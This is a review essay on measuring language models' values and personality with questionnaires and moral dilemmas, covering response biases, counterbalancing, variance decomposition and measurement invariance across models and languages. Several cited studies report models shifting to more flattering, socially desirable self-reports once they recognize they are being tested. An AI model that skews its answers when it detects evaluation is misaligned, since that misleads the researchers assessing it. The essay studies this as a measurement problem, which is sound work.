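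*Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales* (Kreitchmann, Abad and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in human testing. Acquiescence raises correlations between items keyed the same way and lowers them between items keyed in opposite ways, while social desirability biases correlations upward. In the paper's student sample, a statistical correction for desirability also seemed to remove some real agreeableness, because being agreeable is itself desirable and the two are hard to separate.

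The 10–19% of variance that Meyer and colleagues attribute to traits therefore includes any differences in how strongly models lean toward flattering answers, so the share that reflects genuine dispositions could be smaller.

Models skew their answers to personality tests toward socially desirable traits. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave several models a 100-item Big Five test, varying the number of items per prompt. When GPT-4 saw one item at a time, its mean neuroticism was 2.87 and its conscientiousness 3.25. With 20 items per prompt, neuroticism fell to 2.02 and conscientiousness rose to 4.20. Averaged over the five traits, the shift was 1.20 human standard deviations. GPT-4 could recognize a personality survey from five items more than 90% of the time, and telling it that it was taking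 one shifted its scores similarly even with one item per prompt. Reverse-coding every item cut the shift by about half, which suggests that acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever an item states, was only part of the cause.

*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) found a similar shift when four OpenAI models from 2024 answered as a random member of the public. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were healthier when the model saw all the items together. GPT-4o mini's depression score dropped from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27. O'Malley cautions that a longer prompt could change the answers for reasons unrelated to making a good impression.

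Context clearly affects the scores, but it is less clear that presenting items one at a time gives the more honest answers. On an anxiety scale that runs to 21, the four models averaged 13 to 16 when given the items singly, while the general population averages about 3. When the models were given the items together, their scores fell to between 7.6 and 10.1, which is more flattering but also closer to the population average.

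A more direct remedy is to make every option equally flattering. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models play 50 invented people with known personalities, answering either honestly or to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the instruction to impress shifted scores toward the desirable end for all 45 combinations of model and trait. When the models instead chose which of two almost equally desirable statements about different traits described the person better, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. The paired test recovered the intended personalities somewhat less well, perhaps partly because 30 comparisons supply fewer answers than 60 ratings.

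Models instructed to fake a test may distort their answers more than they would unprompted. But distortion is likely to be at least as serious a problem when testing values as when testing personality. Almost any item about honesty, kindness or fairness has an obviously better answer, and a model that has learned to give good-sounding answers will choose it whether or not it would favor honesty when honesty has drawbacks.

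### A common component behind 45 questionnaires

If a few general habits shape how models answer questionnaires, tests of unrelated traits should rank the models similarly. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) checked this with 50 models and 45 questionnaires. The questionnaires covered personality, emotion, well-being and thinking style, and included two well-known measures of values, the Schwartz Values Survey and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

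The study reduced each of 45 questionnaires to a single score per model, then looked for the combination of scores that captured the most variation between models. This combination accounted for 47.1% of the variance. If the scores were unrelated, the best combination would typically account for about 8% by chance. Thirty-two of the questionnaires correlated with the combination at more than 0.5 in absolute value. One of the strongest correlations (0.91) was with a questionnaire that psychologists designed to detect socially desirable responding.

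A large common component is not necessarily an artefact. Anxious people also score high on many questionnaires, and the study has no human sample for comparison. Plisiecki and colleagues used three approaches to investigate what the component represents.

In a first statistical analysis of the items' wording, items more positively related to the component tended to be closer in meaning to words for bodily symptoms and distress, such as "dizziness" and "grief." This was weak evidence, because wording accounted for only about 7% of the variation in how items relate to the component.

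The study then compared its main prompt, which didn't specify who was answering, with one that asked the model to answer as a typical human. When all the models simulated a human, the variance between their answers was about 61% lower. A score weighted toward the items where disagreement fell most had a correlation of 0.86 with the common component. This suggests that the component depends partly on how models describe themselves, since they could largely agree on how a person would answer. Simulating a typical human might also make answers more uniform in general, but a uniform effect would not produce the reproducible differences found between items.

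Finally, three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated the content of 300 items. With the other ratings held constant, items about inner experience were more positively related to the component (a standardized coefficient of 0.23), and socially desirable items were more negatively related to it (−0.41). Models toward one end of the component therefore readily claim feelings and sensations, including unflattering ones, while models toward the other end make fewer such claims and present themselves more favorably. These results concern what models endorse about themselves and are not evidence that any of them has experiences.

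Two of the 20 items on which disagreement fell most came from the Schwartz survey: "I seek out pleasure in life" and "I value my creativity and individuality." Variance between models on these items was 16 and 13 times as large, respectively, under the open prompt as under the human prompt. A low score on the first item would normally suggest that the model places little value on pleasure. It could just as easily mean that the model does not describe itself as having pleasures, which would reveal nothing about how it weighs a user's enjoyment against, say, her savings.

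The content ratings explain only 22.1% of the variation in how items relate to the component. A general tendency to agree could account for part of the rest, but Plisiecki and colleagues did not estimate response bias separately. Even so, the results make it hard to treat scores on 45 questionnaires as 45 separate facts about a model.

The scores are also evidence against the idea that the developer alone determines a model's profile. GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score of all the models (−10.3), while GPT-5.4 scored 1.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.5. If each company gave all its models the same character, and the questionnaires measured it, we would expect models from the same company to have closer scores.

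### How far the conclusion extends

Meyer and colleagues tested personality and risk preference, and acknowledge that their results may not extend to other domains. Values are one such domain, and the content of a moral question might affect a model's answer more than the content of "I like to go to parties" does. The two values questionnaires in the study by Plisiecki and colleagues are a reason for concern, but they don't give a bias share for values comparable to the 81–90% for personality.

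*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Haonan Huang, 2026) is a closer test, and it shows that response bias affects frontier models' moral judgments too. Huang put 20 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted dying and sacrificing one person to save others, to ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models were tested in 23 configurations, with different reasoning settings, over 1.35 million trials. Every configuration showed at least one response bias. The worst case was Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning. Switching the question from whether it approved of an action to whether it opposed it shifted the measured verdict by 0.91, where the largest possible shift is 1. Its answers mostly followed the word "no" and the position of the options.

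A more fundamental objection is that variance measures only how the models differ, so a high bias share is compatible with a strong character that they all share. Developers train their models toward similar ideals of a calm, helpful assistant, so the models may not differ much in character. If all 56 models had an agreeableness of around 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and their biases had a standard deviation of 0.3, the variances would be 0.01 and 0.09. Bias would then account for 90% of the combined variance, even though every model was very agreeable.

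But if that were the explanation, the trait estimates should cluster around 4.5. Meyer and colleagues found that they cluster near 3, the midpoint of the scale, on every trait. We would expect this from models that barely distinguish "I worry about things" from "I keep my cool," since a model that gives both the same answer gets a trait estimate of exactly 3. This answers the objection convincingly for the panel as a whole.

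The artefact explanation is less convincing for the most capable models. In their main analysis, Meyer and colleagues presented items one at a time, the condition in which GPT-4's scores were closest to the midpoint in the experiment by Salecha and colleagues. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that GPT-5 averaged 4.69 for conscientiousness, 4.27 for agreeableness and 2.11 for neuroticism on a Big Five test, all well away from the midpoint of 3. A model could get these scores because it has a definite character or because it gives desirable answers, and it is hard to tell which from a self-report test.

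Finally, a finding about differences between models does not settle whether a single model has dispositions. Two thermometers with different zero errors can disagree about which of two rooms is warmer, yet each can still track the temperature of its own room. Huang found similar consistency within models. Besides asking yes/no questions, he had each model rate the acceptability of both courses of action in every dilemma, using 24 combinations of scale, wording and direction. A model's position on a dilemma, based on these ratings, varied little with the form of the question, typically by about 0.14 on an axis from −1 to 1. One randomly chosen form preserved most of the model's ordering of the dilemmas (a generalizability of 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect).

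When the models stated a decision in their own words and another model classified it, the results agreed closely with the ratings (median correlation 0.87). The free answers had no scale, "yes" or "no", or labeled options, so a shared response bias is unlikely to explain the agreement. Some differences between models also persisted across forms of the question. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, consistently ordered the dilemmas differently from the other models.

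This is good evidence that the models have stable positions on these 20 dilemmas. It is weaker evidence that they have values, because values should also hold across situations, and rewording a dilemma doesn't change the situation. But it counts against the strongest version of the artefact view, that nothing stable would remain once the response bias was removed.

The artefact view is also weaker against profiles drawn from conversations. The models in the studies by Anthropic and by Zhang and colleagues wrote ordinary answers, so they could not favor the high or low end of a rating scale. The models that labeled those answers could still be biased, as the previous section explained.

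## The case that values can be isolated by better design

A third group of researchers accepts that existing profiles mix values with response habits, but thinks a better study could separate them. They argue that habits and values affect the data differently. A habit of giving high numbers raises a model's answers to all items by about the same amount, whereas a value should raise some answers and lower others, depending on what each item describes. Swapping the order of two options can also distinguish a habit of picking the first option from a preference for one option's content, because only the habit will make the model change its choice.

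Researchers can detect these differences by having every model answer every item several times, varying the item's wording and the order of its options. Giving a single questionnaire once is not enough. The forward-reverse test that Meyer and colleagues used is a simple design of this kind, but it gives only one trait score and one bias score per scale. Kriegmair and Wulff's April 2026 study instead examined how each model responds to each item.

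### Splitting a rating into parts

Kriegmair and Wulff used a crossed random-effects model. "Crossed" means that every language model rates every item. "Random effects" means that the analysis treats each set of influences as draws from a bell curve and estimates how wide each curve is. For item i, language model j and repetition k, the rating is

y_ijk = μ + τ_i + β_j + ι_ij + ε_ijk

- μ is the grand mean, the average of all the ratings.
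- τ_i is the consensus on the item, meaning how far above or below the grand mean the models as a group rate it.
- β_j is the model's bias, meaning how far its ratings as a whole lie above or below everyone else's.
- ι_ij is idiosyncrasy, the model's deviation on this particular item once consensus and bias are gone.
- ε_ijk is noise, which varies between repetitions.

Kriegmair and Wulff call τ_i the "trait," but "consensus" is clearer because τ_i describes an item, not a model, and so is unrelated to the trait θ in the previous section.

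To see how the split works, suppose three models rate, from 1 to 7, how wrong an action is in each of three dilemmas.

| | Dilemma 1 | Dilemma 2 | Dilemma 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Model B | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Model C | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean | 5.33 | 4.67 | 3 | 4.33 |

The grand mean is 4.33. Subtracting it from the column means gives the consensus on each dilemma: +1, +0.33 and −1.33. Subtracting it from the row means gives each model's bias: −0.33 for A, +0.67 for B and −0.33 for C. We would therefore expect A to rate the first dilemma 4.33 + 1 − 0.33 = 5. It gave a 6, so its idiosyncrasy there is +1.

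Repeating this for every cell gives A and B the same idiosyncrasies (+1, −0.33 and −0.67) and C different ones (−2, +0.67 and +1.33). An ordinary questionnaire score averages over items, so it would make A and C look identical and B look different. The crossed analysis shows that A and B differ only by a constant, while C orders the dilemmas differently.

With one rating per cell, however, idiosyncrasy and noise are indistinguishable. C's 3 on the first dilemma might be noise, but it probably isn't if C rates that dilemma 3 on five separate occasions.

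The result also depends on which models are in the panel. A and B deviate from the consensus only because C shifts it, and without C their idiosyncrasies would all be zero. Like the bias shares in the previous section, idiosyncrasy measures only how models differ, so a value they all share ends up in the consensus.

### What the word ratings found

Kriegmair and Wulff used single words instead of dilemmas. They asked ten open-weight models, with 14 billion to 235 billion parameters, to rate 107,083 words on 14 scales that psychologists have used with human raters. The scales included how exciting, concrete, funny, and masculine or feminine a word is, and how closely it relates to morality. Each model rated each word five times on each scale with random sampling on, producing about 74.9 million ratings in total.

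On average, consensus accounted for 32.1% of the variance, idiosyncrasy for 16.9%, and bias and noise for the rest. Idiosyncrasy ranged from 4.8% for how positive or negative a word is to 34.0% for its association with men or women. To check that the method does not detect idiosyncrasy where there is none, Kriegmair and Wulff simulated data in which the models differed only in bias and noise. They found less than 0.033% idiosyncrasy on every scale, so chance cannot plausibly explain the real figure.

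They also tested whether a model's idiosyncrasies are consistent across scales. For each model, they predicted its idiosyncrasies on one scale from its own idiosyncrasies on the other 13, then made the same prediction from another model's idiosyncrasies. The specificity ratio is the accuracy of the first prediction divided by the average accuracy of the second. A ratio of 1 would mean that a model's own idiosyncrasies are no more informative than another model's. The average ratio for each model was between 1.74 and 3.43. It was only 1.16 to 1.49 on the raw ratings, which still include the consensus among models and each model's general bias, so removing these made the fingerprints more distinctive.

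This is strong evidence for stable differences between models that a general preference for high or low numbers can't explain. It improves on the questionnaire studies in that respect. But the study used only one prompt for each scale, and repeating one prompt can't reveal an effect that the prompt itself causes.

### Why the wording must vary too

Suppose a model interprets "how wrong is this?" as a question about legality and "how bad is this?" as a question about harm. If a study uses only the first wording, the model will consistently rate illegal but harmless acts as very wrong, and researchers will mistake its interpretation of "wrong" for a stable view of those acts.

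Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates the problem with simulated data in which language models grade students' writing. Repeated runs of the same prompt and model agreed closely (0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect), but a coefficient for how well one rating would generalize to other acceptable prompts and models was only 0.74. Running the same prompt five times raised the coefficient to 0.78, while four runs spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances that produced these numbers, so they show the logic but don't estimate the size of the problem in real models.

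In Haonan Huang's moral judgment study, models rated the same dilemmas in 24 forms. In the typical configuration, about 90% of the variation between forms came from the form itself and about 10% from noise between repeats. Huang also found that 40% of the repeated questions got the same answer every time. An evaluator limited to 24 ratings per dilemma should therefore use most of them on different forms of the question.

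Wording can also swamp the differences between models. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave twelve models ten questions from international values surveys, on subjects such as religion, abortion and national pride. For each model and question they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across random seeds + spread across prompts) / spread between models

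The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations for which they could calculate it, and for GPT-4o on six of the ten questions. These figures probably overstate the noise somewhat, because adding the two spreads gives a larger total than the usual way of combining independent errors, and because some of the 30 prompts had a friendly or combative tone that a model might reasonably respond to. Even so, an evaluator who used just one of these prompts could easily mistake its effect for a difference in values.

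Kriegmair and Wulff can't tell how much of their 16.9% comes from the models themselves and how much from the models' reactions to the wording of the 14 prompts. Their equation would count a wording effect as bias if it moved all words equally, and as idiosyncrasy if it moved some words more than others. They could separate the two sources by testing several wordings of each scale and adding a term for wording to the equation.

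### Counterbalancing the options

When a model chooses between options instead of giving a number, the order and labels of the options also affect its choice. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) reexamined an earlier study of whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. That study had split characteristics such as age unevenly between the options "Case 1" and "Case 2". A model that preferred one label could therefore seem to favor the young, just as a model that preferred option B could seem to favor risk in the gambles.

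Oh and Demberg then gave Llama 2 7B the same scenarios with the labels "(A)" and "(B)". Almost all of its measured preferences reversed, because it nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. Llama 2 7B is a small model from 2023, so the size of this effect is weak evidence about current models. Tests still need counterbalancing, which means presenting each pair of options equally often in each order and under each label, so that a preference for a position or label cancels in the average. *Do language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes using both orders as standard practice.

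### Splitting a yes-or-no answer

Counterbalancing can measure a bias as well as cancel it. Huang (July 2026, later revised) did this for yes/no questions about moral dilemmas. A "yes" to an ordinary question can combine the model's view of the action, which Huang calls its stance, with any pull toward the word "yes," toward whichever option comes first, or toward giving an affirmative verdict.

Each dilemma has one course that follows cost-benefit reasoning, such as sacrificing one person to save several, and another that follows a moral rule. Huang asked whether the model approved of the first course, and separately whether it opposed it. Let p₊ be the probability that the model supports the course when "yes" expresses support, and p₋ the probability when "no" does. Then

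stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias = p₊ − p₋

Suppose a model says "yes" 30% of the time when asked whether it supports a course of action, and "no" 90% of the time when asked whether it opposes it. Its stance is 0.3 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.2, which is slight support. Its bias is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, which is a strong pull toward "no." A model with the same stance and no bias would give the supportive answer 60% of the time to both questions.

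The next step separates the word from its position. Huang measured the bias once with "yes" printed before "no" and once with the order reversed. A pull toward a word stays the same when the order changes, and a pull toward a position changes sign, so

word = (bias with "yes" first + bias with "no" first) / 2

position = (bias with "yes" first − bias with "no" first) / 2

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, the bias was −0.91 with "yes" first and roughly −0.49 with "no" first. The average is −0.70, a bias toward "no." Half the difference is −0.21, a bias toward the option printed last.

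This still leaves the word "yes" tied to the affirmative verdict. Huang separated them by having the models answer with neutral labels, for example "A" for yes and "B" for no. He used every combination of the two questions (approve or oppose), the two assignments of letters, and the two printed orders, eight versions in all. Averaging over the versions cancels any preference for a letter or position. If a model still tends to affirm, whether it is asked about approving or opposing, he calls this verdict attachment.

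The sizes of these biases differ greatly between models. In the table, a positive number means a pull toward "yes" for the word figure, toward the first option for the position figure, and toward the affirmative verdict for the verdict figure. The largest possible pull is 1. The total is the bias when "yes" is printed first, and it equals the sum of the word and position figures, apart from rounding. The verdict figure comes from the separate test with A and B.

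| Model, without extended reasoning | Total | Word | Position | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

An evaluator who compared only "approve" with "oppose" would conclude that GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no bias, even though its verdict attachment was the largest of all the configurations. Reasoning reduced some of these effects. With a reasoning budget, Sonnet 4.5's total fell to about −0.21, and Luna's verdict attachment fell to +0.22 at high effort.

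The size of each part of the split, and even whether it appears, depends on how the evaluator reverses the question. Huang first reversed it by replacing "approve" with "oppose." In a follow-up test of three models, he instead rewrote the whole question to ask about the opposite action. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to between +0.07 and +0.13 across three pairs of labels, too small to distinguish from zero, while its pull toward "no" grew from −0.03 to −0.29. The original score therefore describes Luna under one design and can't be treated as a fixed property of the model.

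The stance estimates were more reliable. Across the 21 configurations that also answered in their own words, the stance from counterbalanced yes/no questions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the stance in the free answers. The lowest correlation, 0.70, was for Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning. A strong bias toward one answer can hide a model's stance. For example, a model that always answers "no" has a p₊ of 0 and a p₋ of 1, so its stance comes out as 0 on every dilemma. Counterbalancing keeps the evaluator from drawing a false conclusion from such answers, but it can't recover the model's view from them.

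### Whether idiosyncrasy is a value

Even if a study follows all this advice, any idiosyncrasy it finds in how models react to particular items could come from differences in knowledge. For example, "mole" can mean an animal, a spy or a mark on the skin. A model that takes it to mean a spy will probably rate it as more exciting and more related to morality than a model that takes it to mean the animal. It will do so every time, and the same reading will affect several scales at once. Differences in training data could therefore produce both the idiosyncrasy and the high specificity ratios that Kriegmair and Wulff report, without any difference in values. The crossed model has no term for knowledge or ability. Propensity models from item response theory, a family of statistical methods that estimate properties of respondents and items together, are one attempt to add such a term.

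Idiosyncrasy can also include a response habit, because the equation removes a constant shift but some models may use more of the scale than others. If a fourth model rated the three dilemmas 5, 4 and 3, it would have the same average and order as model A, but its less extreme ratings would still be recorded as a difference in idiosyncrasy. Differences in scale use probably do not fully explain the word ratings, because deviations that came only from stretching the scale would be about as easy to predict from another model's deviations as from the model's own.

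Rating words is also very different from making choices. Kriegmair and Wulff suggest that rating so many words effectively reveals how a model would evaluate almost any situation, which seems too strong. Their morality scale measures whether the model relates a word to "morality, rules or any other thing that governs my behavior." "Theft" and "charity" could both get a 7, and neither rating would indicate what the model would give up to prevent a theft or support a charity. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences in ratings predict behavior.

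Some evidence suggests that decisions are also less sensitive to wording than questionnaire ratings are. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), models' scores on a 40-item values questionnaire varied by 9.3% of their average across five versions of the prompt, compared with 2.5% for decisions in scenarios. The comparison is only rough because the two tasks use different scores, but it suggests that dilemmas and decisions suit a crossed design better than ratings of words do.

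### When the bias is the value

A more serious objection is that the method may discard the values the evaluator wants to measure. In the worked example, model B rated every dilemma one point more wrong than model A did, and the analysis removes this difference as bias. But B might be a harsher judge, and harshness is plausibly a value. Kriegmair and Wulff found that morality stood out among their scales for its substantial bias, so the problem arises where values are most likely to matter.

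Research on human taste has a similar ambiguity. The "beholder index" estimates how much of people's judgments of faces or voices reflects private rather than shared taste. According to *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, the index has more than one version, and the versions differ in how they treat absolute differences between raters. We can't tell from the variance alone whether a rater who gives high scores overall has generous taste or just likes high numbers.

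Reversing the scale can often show whether model B is harsher than model A or just tends to give higher numbers. Suppose the evaluator also asks how acceptable each action is, from 1 to 7. Model A, which rated the actions 6, 4 and 2 for wrongness, should now answer 2, 4 and 6. If B is harsher, it should answer 1, 3 and 5. If B judges the actions as A does but tends to give high numbers, it should answer 3, 5 and 7. As with forward and reverse questionnaire items, a crossed design needs both directions of the scale before anyone can interpret its bias term. Meyer and colleagues traced so much of the variation in personality scores to response bias that a preference for certain numbers is a reasonable first guess for questionnaires, though there is less basis for assuming it in moral judgments.

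The same question arises when a model keeps answering "no." In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 218 moral scenarios in two versions each. In one version of a scenario, a friend is waiting for permission to kill a badly injured deer, and the model must decide whether to have him do it. In the other, the friend is going to kill the deer, and the model must decide whether to stop him. Answering "no" both times lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second. Lee and colleagues classify this pattern as omission bias, a preference for inaction whatever the outcome. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed it in 6.3% of scenarios and Gemma 3 12B in 55.0%. The researchers had selected scenarios on which ethical theories disagree, and the rates were lower on the ones they left out.

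A preference for inaction could be a moral position, since many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it. But "no" meant inaction in every question, so a model biased toward the word "no" would get the same score as a model with that belief. If the second version asked "Will you let your friend go ahead?", inaction would be a "yes", and a model that chose it would be showing a preference for inaction rather than for the word "no".

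Gemini 3 Flash in Huang's study is the most convincing example so far of a difference in values that survives such checks. On a scale from −1 (favoring the moral rule) to +1 (favoring the cost-benefit course), it scored +0.99 on a dilemma set in Rwanda, while the other models averaged about −0.67. It gave high ratings when high meant acceptable and low ratings when low did, so its score doesn't just reflect a bias toward high numbers. It also didn't favor the cost-benefit course on every dilemma, scoring −0.98 on one named for Robin Hood, in line with the other models.

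Huang read about 20 of its raw responses to the dilemmas where it differed most. The model argued for its position before giving a number, mostly by weighing outcomes, whereas other models emphasized moral constraints. It also chose the same course when it answered in its own words. This is the pattern of model C in the worked example, with a recognizable principle behind it. Neither a difference in word knowledge nor any of the response habits he measured would be likely to produce it.

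## Do the tests mean the same thing for every model and language?

Comparing Gemini 3 Flash with other models, or claiming that one model is more cautious or agreeable than another, assumes that the dilemmas and rating scales work the same way for all of them. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. A test is measurement invariant if respondents with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of scores, whatever group they belong to.

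The standard formal definition is William Meredith's, from 1993. Let x be the answers, θ the trait, g the group and F the distribution of answers. The test is invariant if

F(x | θ, g) = F(x | θ)

for all values of x, θ and g. Once we know how cautious a model is, learning that OpenAI built it, or that it is answering in Chinese, should not change our prediction of its answers.

### From equal structure to equal noise

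Researchers usually check invariance with a factor model, which treats each answer as a straight-line function of the trait:

x_i = a_i + λ_i·θ + ε_i

The intercept a_i is the expected answer to item i when θ is zero. The loading λ_i is how many points the answer rises for each unit of the trait, and ε_i is noise. Researchers estimate these quantities in each group, then check how many they can set equal across groups without making the fit noticeably worse. The table lists the four usual levels, and each level after the first keeps the conditions of the one above it and adds another.

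| Level | What must be equal across groups | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which trait | Describing the groups with the same traits, but not comparing their scores |
| Metric | Loadings | Comparing how the trait changes or relates to other things |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Comparing average levels of the trait |
| Strict | Amount of noise | Comparing the spread and reliability of raw scores |

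Averages require equal intercepts because an intercept can imitate a trait. If groups A and B have equal loadings, the difference between their average answers to an item is

(a_iA − a_iB) + λ_i·(average θ in A − average θ in B)

and only the second term concerns the trait. Metric invariance alone is still useful. It would let an evaluator conclude that a new system prompt raised caution twice as much in one model as in another, because a constant intercept drops out when we subtract the score before the change from the score after it. But most claims about value profiles compare average levels, so they need scalar invariance.

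### How three items can create a difference

In a hypothetical ten-item caution scale, every intercept is 0 and every loading is 1, so the expected answer equals the trait level. Models from developers A and B all have a trait level of 3. But three items mention money, and developer B has trained its models to warn about money regardless of the stakes, which raises their answers to those items by one point. A's models average 3.0. B's models score 3 on seven items and 4 on three, so they average (7·3 + 3·4)/10 = 3.3. An evaluator would see a 0.3-point difference in caution, although the models are equally cautious.

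An item-by-item comparison can reveal the problem. The evaluator matches models on the trait and checks whether the developer still predicts the answer to a single item. Psychologists call any remaining difference differential item functioning. A common test fits this regression to each item:

x_i = a_i + λ_i·T + d_i·G + e_i·T·G + ε_i

T is the score used for matching, and G is 0 for A's models and 1 for B's. A nonzero d_i means the intercepts differ, and a nonzero e_i means the loadings differ.

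Nobody can observe θ, so T has to come from the test itself, and the total score is contaminated by the money items. A model from B with a trait level of 3 has a total of 3.3, so the evaluator matches it with a model from A whose trait level is 3.3. The money items then look 0.7 too high for B, and the other seven look 0.3 too low. Evaluators usually fix this by removing the items with the largest gaps and matching again on the rest. Matching on the seven other items gives the correct gaps, which are 1 for each money item and 0 for the others. The evaluator can then compare the developers on those seven items.

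This procedure assumes that most items are sound. The data would look the same if B's models really had a trait level of 4 and seven items understated it by a point. If all ten items were one point too high for B, no item would stand out, and the evaluator would record a full point of extra caution. Item-level tests can therefore find items that differ from the rest of the scale, but they can't detect an error shared by every item.

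### Human tests on AI respondents

Psychologists used human answers to estimate how strongly each item on a personality test relates to a trait (its loading). In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue that it is wrong to treat a model's score on such a test as a measure of the same trait without first checking that the test works for models. The items might relate to the trait differently in models. The trait itself might also not apply to them, because the Big Five summarize regularities in the behavior of people with bodies and social lives. Anxiety may be meaningless for a language model, and some dimensions that distinguish models may have no human counterpart.

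To demonstrate the problem, they gave GPT-4 a 60-item Big Five inventory 100 times with random sampling and estimated the loadings from the variation between runs. The table shows the results for the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things," which should reflect openness and little else.

| Trait | Loading in 470 people | Loading in 100 runs of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.60 | 0.25 |
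| Conscientiousness | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Agreeableness | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.24 |

With standardized scores, the squared loading is the share of variance that a trait explains. Openness explains about 36% of the variance in people's answers to this item but only 6% in GPT-4's.

This demonstration is weaker than the argument it supports. The human loadings come from differences between people, and the GPT-4 loadings from differences between runs of one model. If GPT-4 had a fixed level of openness, its runs would differ only by chance, and we would expect loadings near zero. The same would be true of a person with a fixed personality who took the test 100 times. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable. They say they also failed to find invariance in their earlier work, where they created variation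 with personas or a random first answer.

Comparisons between models are more relevant to value profiles, and they also count against the human structure. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) found that four of the Big Five traits collapsed into one dimension, with correlations of at least 0.92. Scores that correlate this strongly share at least about 85% of their variance, so reporting them as separate traits adds very little. The paper also compares base models with versions trained to follow instructions, and suggests that this training moves scores toward socially desirable traits. If developers apply such training to different degrees, several desirable traits would rise together across models, which could explain the collapse.

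Meyer and colleagues found that forward and reverse items rise and fall together in models but not in people, which is another failure at the configural level.

The evidence is more mixed when models play particular people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them complete workplace questionnaires. They compared the loadings in the models' answers with those in the employees' answers, using Tucker's congruence coefficient:

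φ = Σ λ_i·μ_i / √(Σ λ_i² · Σ μ_i²)

where λ_i and μ_i are an item's loadings in the two groups. This coefficient can be misleadingly high. If three items have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in people and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in a model, φ is 0.97 even though the order is reversed. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore checked whether the match was better than it would be after shuffling the items. On a scale of work engagement, it was no better than chance for 10 of the 37 models. The other 27 passed, but passing shows only that they can reproduce some of the structure of human answers when given a human to imitate.

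There is still a case for starting from human tests. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Psychometrics* that models learn from text that reflects the personalities, values and biases of the people who wrote it, and so acquire analogous traits, "metaphorically speaking." That is plausible, but an analogous trait may not produce the same pattern of answers in a model as in a person, so researchers would still have to estimate its loadings in models.

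Designing a test for AI doesn't solve the problem either. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, a widely used knowledge benchmark, has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions. Extra training on law could raise a model's average score considerably without making it more generally intelligent. A value test has the same weakness if one developer has trained its models on situations similar to the test items.

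### The same test in another language

Psychologists treat a translated questionnaire as a separate instrument and must test it for invariance, meaning that it measures the same thing as the original, before comparing scores. A translated item may be more formal, more extreme or more religious in tone than the original. For language models, the training data in each language may also link equivalent words to different things.

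Models' answers change with language. *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) found that GPT gave more interdependent and holistic answers in Chinese, and more independent and analytic ones in English. A critical reply, *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs* (2025), points out that uneven training data, grammar or the way models split text into units could produce this pattern without any cultural orientation. The difference matters to someone who asks for advice in Chinese, whatever its cause. Only the further claim that GPT holds different values in the two languages needs a test that measures the same thing in both.

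In October 2026, news outlets reported on a larger comparison in Royal Society Open Science, *Cultural bias or universal traits?*. It gave a 60-item Big Five inventory to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Mistral's Le Chat, according to PCWPlus' Hungarian report, *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*. Each model took the inventory 30 times in English and 30 times in Chinese, and Le Chat also took it in French. Language changed the profiles of several models. But RedUSERS's *Los idiomas cambian la personalidad de los chatbots* (2026) notes that the profiles did not reflect the outlook of the countries where the models were built. The results are therefore hard to attribute to a national character that each developer passed on to its model.

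If switching languages changed only the trait, the score on each item in a scale should shift in proportion to that item's loading. In the nine-model study by Shao and colleagues, scores across the seven questionnaires tended to be higher in Chinese for purity, loyalty, authority and dominance, and higher in English for fairness, agreeableness and emotional stability. The item-level effects differed between models and were concentrated in a subset of the items, which suggests that the shifts weren't proportional to the loadings. The money items in the example would produce roughly this pattern, but nine models are too few to test that properly.

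Kimi-K2 gave no valid answer to 34% of the items in English, even after repeated attempts, compared with 6% in Chinese. Shao and colleagues averaged the remaining answers, so two scores for the same measure may be based on different items.

Some differences between models carry over between the two languages, even though scores in the two may not be comparable. A classifier trained on answers in one language identified the model from its answers in the other with up to 78% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. The best accuracy within a single language was about 84%.

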